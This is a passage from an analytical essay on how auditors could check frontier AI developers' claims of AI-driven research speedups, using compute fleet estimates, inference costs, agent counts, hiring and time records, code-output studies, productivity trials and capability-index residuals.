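| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
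| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo, Amazon's data centers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Two data centers, SpaceX's share-sale filings |

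SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are known to be in its two Colossus data centers near Memphis. For Google and Meta, Epoch can estimate the parent company's fleet from chip sales but has to guess how much of it the AI lab gets. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but DeepMind's share could still be anywhere from about a third to two thirds of the total. Epoch calls its estimate of the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy".

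Chip makers' sales, which an AI developer doesn't control, limit how much compute it could have. By Epoch's count, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. These totals are too large to test any single developer's claim. Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud companies, but it didn't give a figure.

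Satellite images can show when a site expands. SpaceX reported 1 GW of capacity for March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch used a satellite-based model to estimate that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January. Large sites also need permits and grid connections, so local authorities and utilities hold records of them.

Cloud companies' accounts can put an upper bound on a customer's spending, even when they do not name the customer. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported about $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate of its CoreWeave contract.

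Lenders and landlords have some of the most detailed records of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five sites under development for Anthropic, with about $15.2 billion in loans and room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Investors have committed another $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google chip systems, which Anthropic will lease. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so their payment records should show roughly when Anthropic's capacity grew. Other companies hold most of the records because Anthropic owns little of what it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the company's $482 million of spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

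Developers control their power disclosures, statements about how they allocate chips, and figures they give to the press. Share-sale filings fall between these and outside evidence, because the company writes them but is legally liable for false statements. Outside evidence is better at exposing a total that is too low than one that is too high. If Anthropic declared 400,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, the Indiana campus alone would show that the figure was too low. An auditor could not disprove a declaration of two million, because they could not rule out rented capacity that nobody had linked to the company.

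Outside estimates also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch analyst Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A fleet that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so an end-2025 figure is of little use for testing a speedup claimed for late 2026.

### How developers divide their compute

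Experiments use only part of a developer's compute, and satellite images and electricity records do not show whether a building is training a model, running experiments, serving customers or running the developer's own research agents. The public evidence on that split covers two developers, and nearly all of it comes from them.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
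|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% |

Epoch's OpenAI figures are based on press reports. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites another estimate, that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. For 2024, Epoch also estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. That split is the most useful one for Greenblatt's formula, but it is almost two years old and predates developers running research agents on a large scale.

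The newer Anthropic figures come from the prospectus the company filed on October 26, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic reported how much of its compute spending went to serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the rest. Free access to Claude took at most 7% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate those three. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

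The missing detail changes what an auditor would conclude. Anthropic's combined spending on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9-fold in a year. If compute grew in line with spending and experiments kept the same share, the formula attributes a 2.05x rise in research output to compute. But if internal inference went from 5% of this spending to 30%, experiment compute grew only about 3.6-fold, and its contribution falls to about 1.8x. The filing is compatible with both estimates, and an auditor would need internal records, such as logs of what each chip was running, to tell which is closer.

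Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that introduced its automation index, also proposes compute allocation as a regular public measure. The first results cover one week in July. Safety work received 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI agents directed, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports. Neither percentage gives the total compute the agents used. But Anthropic could not have calculated the 12% without an estimate of that total, so an auditor could ask for the figure for at least that week.

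## How much inference compute a claimed speedup would need

An AI agent works only while chips run the model behind it, so a claim that agents do much of a developer's research implies a minimum amount of internal inference. An auditor can estimate that minimum with one formula:

chips needed = agents running at once × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The developer can count its running agents from its logs. Tokens per agent is an average over the whole time an agent is open, including time spent waiting for a program to finish. Tokens per chip depends on the model's size, the type of chip and how many requests the chip handles at once.

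Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Suppose each agent generates 25 tokens a second on average, and each H100-equivalent generates 100 tokens a second across all the agents it serves. The agents would then need 7,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the 1.19 million that Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

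Both rates are assumptions, and they leave out the tokens that agents read. An agent rereads the record of its work before each new step, so it reads far more tokens than it writes, although chips can reuse some of their earlier calculations. But even if every agent needed a whole H100-equivalent, the total would be 2.5% of the end-2025 fleet, or between 1.7% and 3.6% across Epoch's interval. The share of the August fleet would be smaller, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly.

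### What Anthropic counts as an agent

Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). For 30,000 agents over 31 days, that is about 1,075 decisions per agent per day, or one every 80 seconds. This rate is low, since a model can open a file or start a command within a few seconds, so many of the agents were probably waiting for tests, experiments or people.

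The number of transcripts, which are records of an agent's work, is harder to explain. Mint reports that a monitoring system that reviews this work afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today reports that it flags one or two per 1,000. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The agents made about 226 million decisions a week, so the average transcript would contain only two to five decisions.

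The implied transcripts also seem too short for the tasks that Claude leads. If 30,000 agents run around the clock, they work about 5 million hours a week, so the average transcript would cover three to six minutes. If the average transcript covered an hour, there would be only 5 million a week, and the system would be flagging 2% of them, not 0.1% to 0.2%.

Several differences in definition could reconcile the figures. A transcript may be one piece of a longer session, or the record of a sub-agent, which another agent starts for a single task and then closes. The monitoring system may also cover more than research and engineering agents, such as ordinary staff conversations with Claude. Or Anthropic may count several actions as one decision. If a transcript contained 50 actions, the agents would be taking 2.5 to 5 billion actions a week, 11 to 22 times the published number of decisions.

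If the short transcripts belong to sub-agents, the compute estimate does not change, but if each decision covers many actions, the estimate could rise more than tenfold. An auditor should therefore ask for the total number of tokens the agents processed, broken down by model, because that number does not depend on how the company defines an agent or a decision.

### A second route through token prices

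OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents in dollars, which gives another way to estimate chip use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* says that in mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates outside customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days (about 25 hours) for each one a researcher worked, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock.

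The average is well above the median because a few people use far more than the rest. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities such as incomes, the two figures imply an average of about $3,800 a day. At 25 agent-hours a day, that is about $150 per agent-hour.

OpenAI pays much less than that for the compute, because API prices include a profit. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the difference. Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May, which suggests about $14 billion of revenue for the half-year. Customers therefore paid roughly six times what the compute cost. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, an agent-hour costs the company about $25.

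The last step is to convert dollars to chips. An H100-equivalent cost about $1.95 an hour at the end of 2024, and Epoch puts the rise during 2026 at about 30%, so $2.50 is a reasonable guess. At that price, $25 an hour pays for 10 H100-equivalents per agent. Anthropic may be paying much more at Colossus 1, which it rents from SpaceXAI. The rent is up to $15 billion a year and also covers part of a second site, so Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents cost at most about $5.70 an hour each. At that rate, $25 pays for four or five.

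If Anthropic's agents also needed 10 H100-equivalents each, 30,000 of them would need 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of its end-2025 fleet, or about a tenth of its August fleet if its compute grew fourfold a year. This is 40 times the first estimate, probably in part because the two companies count agents differently. To match OpenAI's ratio of agents to researchers, Anthropic would need about 30,000 researchers, far more than it employs. Its count probably includes many agents that are open but idle. If a busy agent makes a decision every 10 seconds, agents that average one every 80 seconds are busy an eighth of the time. The 30,000 would then equal 3,750 constantly busy agents, which would need 37,500 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the end-2025 fleet.

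### The inference needed for a 2x or 5x speedup

An auditor can also start from a claimed speedup and calculate the inference compute it would require. Under the formula in Redwood Research's essay, doubling the speed of overall progress without more experiment compute takes a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3x, and making progress five times as fast takes about 34x.

Agents add labor mostly in parallel, so the stepping-on-toes loss applies to them. A simple way to allow for this is to treat N times as much parallel labor as equivalent to a serial acceleration of N^λ, where λ is below 1. A serial acceleration of 5.3x then takes about 11 times the original labor if λ is 0.7, and about 28 times if λ is 0.5.

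The table applies this to a developer with 1,000 researchers. It assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a researcher's, that agents work three eight-hour shifts a day, and that each agent needs 10 H100-equivalents. Both values of λ are also assumptions.

| Claimed speedup in overall progress | λ | Total labor needed, compared with staff alone | Agents running at once | H100-equivalents for agents |
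|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.7 | 11x | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 2x | 0.5 | 28x | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 5x | 0.7 | 157x | 52,000 | 520,000 |
| 5x | 0.5 | 1,180x | 394,000 | 3.9 million |

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A claimed 2x speedup would need only 2% to 5% of that fleet per 1,000 researchers, while a claimed 5x speedup would need from 30% to more than 200%. The inference check is therefore weak against modest claims and much stronger against large ones.

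Running the agents may also take chips away from experiments. If internal inference takes 30% of the chips that used to run experiments, the exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute implies a 15% loss of research output. Doubling overall progress would then require a labor acceleration of 7.1x instead of 5.3x. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has warned that the availability of compute may increasingly determine how fast its experiments can run.

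Before calling a claim overstated, an auditor should calculate the least inference compute that could support it under generous assumptions. AI can speed up a researcher's own work with little loss from parallel effort, so λ could be close to 1. An agent-hour might be worth three hours of a researcher's time, and each agent might need only 4.4 H100-equivalents, which is what $25 an hour buys at the Colossus price. On these assumptions, a developer with 1,000 researchers would still need about 16,000 H100-equivalents for a 5x speedup. If its logs showed only 1,000 in use, the claim would be very hard to defend.

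A true speedup claim could appear to lack enough inference compute if token prices fell or the developer switched its agents to a smaller model that does the same work on fewer chips. An auditor who compared only dollars or chips over time could mistake either change for a fall in use. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to $0.99 on September 5, so a constant budget would have bought twice as many tokens by September.

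### Why ample inference does not confirm a claim

A developer can have the minimum inference compute and still get a small speedup, because failed work uses compute too. The November update to OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded on their own in 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

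Companies can also encourage staff to use AI for its own sake. ITPro reports that Uber spent its whole annual AI budget in four months after rewarding staff for using more tokens. An auditor who saw only Uber's token records might conclude that AI had transformed the company's work.

Human work may limit the speedup even when agents succeed. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web) reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that does not get faster limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review used to take 20% of working time and agents did everything else instantly, work would be at most five times as fast. If review took half the time, the limit would be 2x, and extra inference could not raise it.

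OpenAI's figures show how much faster usage can grow than its value to research. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at API prices, four times the mid-August figure, and usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

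Greenblatt's exponents convert these answers into a labor acceleration. Losing 30% of experiment compute lowers research output as much as losing a labor acceleration of about 1.34x. Losing 40% of headcount is like losing an acceleration of at most 1.67x, since having fewer people hurts less than having slower ones. The researchers therefore valued their agents at a labor acceleration of roughly 1.3x to 1.7x, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.1x to 1.2x. The survey is a weak measure, because people find such trades hard to judge and "team compute" may include the chips that run the agents. Still, the answers imply a much smaller speedup than a fourfold rise in usage over two months might suggest.

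OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with measures of agent use. METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of agents with the cost of people, has a similar limit. It measures what AI can do alone and provides very little information about how much faster AI makes researchers, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR thinks a controlled experiment, in which the same researchers work with and without AI, would be far more informative, though hard to organize.

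### A rising internal share as a sign of understatement

If a developer understates its speedup, its internal inference compute should be higher than the reported speedup would require. The developer can lower the reported figure by choosing a cautious survey question or a narrow definition of AI's contribution, but it still has to give chips to the agents that produce the speedup.

The share of research compute that goes to agents is a better signal than total internal inference, which grows with the company, because the share reflects what the developer gives up to run agents. If the developer divides its chips to maximize research output, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for spending, the exponent for agent inference equals 0.45 times the ratio of agent chips to experiment chips. If agents use 5% of research compute, the exponent is about 0.024, and doubling their inference would raise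 research output by less than 2%. If they use 30%, the exponent is about 0.19, and doubling their inference would raise output by 14%.

Suppose a developer reports a constant speedup of 1.2x while the agents' share of its research compute rises from 5% to 30%. The growing share suggests that agents have become far more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with a constant speedup. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as having overestimated how useful the agents would be, but an auditor should ask for it.

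OpenAI's figures show how an auditor might notice such a shift from outside. Average usage in October was about $11,400 per researcher per day by the lognormal calculation, three times the mid-August figure. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, it rose by only about a quarter in those two months. The agents' share of that compute therefore probably more than doubled, unless researchers had moved to a model with higher prices or a larger profit margin. OpenAI published the increase itself, so the figures are not evidence of understatement. But a developer that showed the same increase and reported no change in its speedup would have a discrepancy to explain.

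The share of research compute that goes to agents will eventually level off. If agents did nearly all the research labor, their best share under the same formula would be about 46% when λ is 0.7 and 38% when it is 0.5, with the rest going to experiments. A developer near that level could keep speeding up as its models improved while the share stayed flat, so the signal is most useful before agents do most of the research labor.

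The developer also decides what to label as inference. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, chips spend much of their time running the model, and a developer could count that as either training or inference. Agents also start experiments, so a developer could record the compute used by an agent and its experiment together. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of compute relatively easy for companies to track and a good candidate for confidential reporting to governments. That reporting would reveal understatement only if the categories stayed the same from one report to the next and an auditor compared them with a sample of the jobs the chips actually ran.

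## What headcount, hiring and researchers' time can show

Staff records do not depend on how a developer labels its chips, so they offer a separate check on a claimed speedup. But heavy hiring alone does not show that a speedup is overstated. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive, a developer needs only a quarter as many to do the same amount of research, but there is little reason to think it wants only that amount. OpenAI would fail a test that assumed it did. It had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, and in September it announced its automated research intern.

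### Why headcount can rise as AI improves

Cheaper AI reduces demand for researchers if AI substitutes for them and raises it if AI complements them. An AI agent that could do everything a researcher does would be a substitute, so a developer would use whichever cost less, and its research staff would shrink as agents became cheaper.

An agent that writes code but cannot decide what to test complements researchers. Suppose a project takes eight hours of coding and two hours of choosing the experiment and judging the result. Once agents do the coding, a researcher can finish five projects in the time one used to take. If each extra project is worth as much as before, one more researcher is now worth up to five times as much, and the developer has a reason to hire. That reason disappears when AI can also choose the experiments and judge the results. Headcount could therefore rise for years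 and then fall abruptly.

Anthropic's June 2026 publication gives some support to both predictions. It reports far more new ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue, which is a reason to hire, but it also claims that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, which would reduce the need for more staff.

The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how far apart the predictions are, assuming a labor acceleration of 4x and no change in pay or chip prices.

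| What stays fixed | Researchers the developer would want |
|---|---|
| Research output and compute | A quarter as many |
| The research budget | The same number |
| Compute, and the value of each unit of research | 5.4 times as many |

The last figure falls to about 3.5 times if λ, the allowance for people duplicating each other's work, is 0.7. Developers racing each other are probably closer to the last row than the first. Either way, total headcount is not enough to rule out a 4x claim.

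### How outsiders estimate headcount

Total headcount also includes people who do no research. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, most of OpenAI's new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, and Reuters could not verify the figures. Suppose 1,500 of the original 4,500 employees were researchers. The research staff would grow by 23% if a tenth of the 3,500 new hires were researchers, and by 117% if half were.

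Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn could help separate the two groups, but people write their own job titles. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", which hides the distinction. Some staff have no profile, and others don't update theirs when they leave. These errors distort estimates of growth less than estimates of totals, provided they stay about the same size from year to year.

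Job postings measure what a company advertises. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, listed 749 open roles in August 2026, one of them more than three years old. OpenAI's plan implied a net gain of almost 400 people a month, so 749 roles would cover about two months of that growth if each led to one hire. But one posting can lead to many hires or none, and FirstIn counts filled and withdrawn roles together.

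US employers must file a form with the Department of Labor before they hire someone on an H-1B work visa, and the department publishes the job title, location and base salary. The filings leave out citizens and permanent residents, and some cover renewals or hires that never happened. An auditor with access to the company should use payroll records instead and check them against tax payments, since some companies have invented staff.

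### Staffing figures that are more informative

The most useful headcount covers only research staff. Chan and colleagues would leave out people who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff, and would report the rest by team. An auditor can then remove the effect of hiring from a claimed speedup. Suppose a developer says AI has made its algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast as a year ago, while its research staff doubled and its experiment compute tripled. With Greenblatt's exponents, the extra staff and compute alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55 × 3^0.45, or 2.4. AI could explain the rest by making the staff only 1.1 times as fast, or 1.3 times if λ is 0.7. AI may have contributed more, because ideas get harder to find, but the developer would have to show it.

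A shrinking research staff can show that a reported speedup is too low. If the staff halved while compute and the pace of progress stayed the same, the remaining researchers would have to be 1.6 to 2 times as fast. A reported speedup of 1.2x would then be an understatement, unless the people who left had contributed little.

Compute per researcher equals the number of experiments each researcher runs multiplied by the average size of an experiment, measured in compute, so it can be used to check claims about the number of experiments. If researchers reportedly run five times as many experiments on the same compute per person, the average experiment must have shrunk to a fifth of its former size, which can be checked against the developer's job records. Experiment counts can also help detect an understated speedup. A tenfold rise in experiments per researcher, with no loss of size or quality,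 would be hard to reconcile with a reported speedup of 1.2x.

Public figures allow only a crude version of this ratio. Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 comes to about 390 per employee at March's headcount. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2026 while its staff reached 8,000, the ratio would be about 870. OpenAI can therefore hire thousands of people and still greatly increase its compute per employee.

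Chan and colleagues define the capital share of research spending as:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

When work moves from staff to agents, spending moves from salaries to compute. A developer that says agents do most of its research should therefore have a rising capital share, meaning compute's share of total spending on staff, compute and other costs. A flat share is weaker evidence against a claim that AI has only made researchers faster, because with Greenblatt's exponents, faster researchers do not change how a cost-minimizing developer divides its budget. But if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 0.5, a labor acceleration of 4x would cut the staff's part of the budget from 55% to 38%, because faster researchers need more chips.

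Chip prices can also change the capital share. A developer that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. A 30% rise in chip prices, Epoch's estimate for 2026, would raise it to 84% with no change in how anyone works. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9-fold in a year, so its capital share must have risen unless its other research costs grew as fast. Larger training runs could explain the whole rise.

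The pay a developer offers new hires reflects what it expects one more researcher to add. In Greenblatt's formula, a 4x labor acceleration with unchanged staff and compute makes an extra researcher worth about 2.1 times as much. A developer reporting that acceleration should be raising its offers or hiring quickly, and if it is doing neither, the 4x figure is doubtful. If offers to junior engineers fall while offers to people who choose research directions rise, AI may be replacing more work than the developer reports. But competition for famous researchers can produce the same pattern, and the pay ranges in job postings usually leave out stock.

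### Researchers' time

Time records can give an actual estimate of the speedup. Suppose that meetings and choosing experiments, which AI does not speed up, used to take 20% of a researcher's time and now take 30%. If each project still needs the same amount of both, the researcher must be finishing 1.5 times as many projects. Applying the CES function to a researcher's hours gives a more general version:

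speedup per researcher = (share of time on unaccelerated tasks now ÷ share before)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The implied speedup is 1.5x at σ = 0 and 2.25x at σ = 0.5. A 4x speedup would require unaccelerated tasks to take 80% of researchers' time at σ = 0 and 40% at σ = 0.5. The test stops working as σ approaches 1, because the shares of time then barely change, even when the speedup is large.

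The result also depends heavily on the share of time that unaccelerated tasks originally took, which may be small. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they described high-level planning as crucial to a project but said it took relatively little time. If unaccelerated tasks originally took 10% of the time instead of 20%, the estimate at σ = 0 doubles from 1.5x to 3x. A developer cannot reliably reconstruct that share if it did not record how its researchers spent their time before it adopted AI tools.

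Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on a researcher's screen, separating direct research, such as writing code and analyzing results, from prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging its behavior. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and suggests asking researchers how much AI helps with each.

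Review time is harder to interpret, because it may rise as AI produces more work and then fall as people stop checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no trace of AI, and that rate held steady from early 2024. For contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Low review time could therefore mean that AI does very little of the work or a great deal of it.

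### More code than results

Companies often measure productivity by counting code, and that count can rise much faster than what the code achieves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

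The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues then compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46x. An auditor who attributed the full 2.09x to AI would also be counting the effects of other changes at the company. The 1.46x estimate could be too high or too low, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

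The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers reversed changes at about the same rate as before, which suggests that quality did not collapse. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

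*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gain at stages closer to a finished product. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the study counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
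|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Code commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. If the two had equal weight at the start and human effort stayed fixed, unlimited AI output at one stage would raise the output of the next by only 26%. The number of new apps across four large marketplaces rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not.

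Agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines of code about 8.4-fold and releases by 20%. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, so the same ratio would imply a gain of about 1.2x, far below the 2.8x that Kwa calculated from the same eightfold rise. The ratio may not apply to Anthropic, because Anthropic's figure counts code that passed review and a research team can use an experiment without releasing software. Kwa also considered a σ below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic's researchers. An auditor could narrow the gap between the two estimates by counting something closer to a result, such as the number of methods the AI company adopted in its next training run.

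### Trials in which developers felt faster

Randomly assigning AI use avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use it. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial tested early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it is still a reason to distrust staff estimates of speedup such as Anthropic's 4x.

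METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

The second trial probably missed the largest gains. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR concluded that the estimates were probably too low and were only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown.

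An AI developer could run a better trial on its own staff, because it already pays them and assigns much of their work. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, in which people are more likely to accept working without AI. Managers would need to choose the tasks before randomization, so that participants could not hold back the ones where AI helps most.

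## Capability gains that training compute does not explain

Since the research is meant to produce better models, an auditor can test a claimed speedup against the models' scores as well as against hours, pay and code. Rising scores alone are weak evidence of a speedup, because a developer can raise them by training on more chips with its existing methods. The auditor has to subtract that part of the gain, and the remainder is called the residual.

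### Calculating the residual

The subtraction needs the gain on a capability index, the growth in training compute, and the number of points that ten times the compute would add if the methods stayed the same:

residual = gain in index points − (points per tenfold compute × log10 of the growth in training compute)

The calculation uses the logarithm of compute because each tenfold increase in compute tends to add a similar amount of capability. Suppose a developer's best model scores 150, and a year later its best model, trained on 4.5 times the compute, scores 164. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points, a 4.5-fold increase adds 6.5, since log10 of 4.5 is 0.65. The residual for the year is the remaining 7.5 points of the 14-point gain.

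A claimed speedup implies how large the next year's residual should be. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the residual should rise from 7.5 points to 15. If the developer claims that overall progress has doubled, the total gain should rise from 14 points to 28. Training compute still supplies 6.5 of those points, so the residual has to reach 21.5, almost three times its old level.

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow took the growth of American output, subtracted the part that extra capital and labor could explain, and attributed the rest to technical change. This remainder, called the Solow residual, also includes the effects of everything else that influences output, as well as errors in measuring capital and labor.

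The residual in AI is also a mixture of better algorithms, better training data and compute that nobody counted. Epoch AI's compute estimates add up the two main stages of training and leave out side uses such as generating synthetic data (training text written by other models), according to an essay it wrote with people from Google DeepMind. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating that text took about a quarter of the compute budget for pre-training. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, causes a bigger distortion. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. An auditor who counted only the student's training would record a roughly 30-fold efficiency gain.

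The gain from a small amount of well-used compute also falls almost entirely in the residual. OpenAI probably built o1 from the older GPT-4o, with less than 10% more compute for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%. An extra 10% of ordinary compute would be worth about 0.4 index points. The rest of the gain was a real improvement in method, but the calculation cannot show whether people or AI systems found it.

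The number of points gained from a tenfold increase in training compute is also uncertain. A developer can measure it by training models of several sizes with the same method, but an outsider has to infer it from estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains, such as the 2.5x to 10x a year that Cunningham and colleagues collected. If scores rise 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, a tenfold increase in compute adds 13.3 points if efficiency grows 2.5x a year and 8.5 points if it grows 10x. Training compute then accounts for between 5.5 and 8.7 of the 14 points.

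### How a capability index is built

A single test cannot track models for long, because new models soon answer nearly every question on it. Capability indices solve this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula for a math index:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

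Each model has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a value *a*, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were scored on different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

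The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scales every other score relative to those two.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's index.

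### Anthropic's test for a bend

Anthropic uses the AECI to look for a change in its rate of progress. It takes each model's best configuration, keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones, and plots them by date. Then it chooses one model as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

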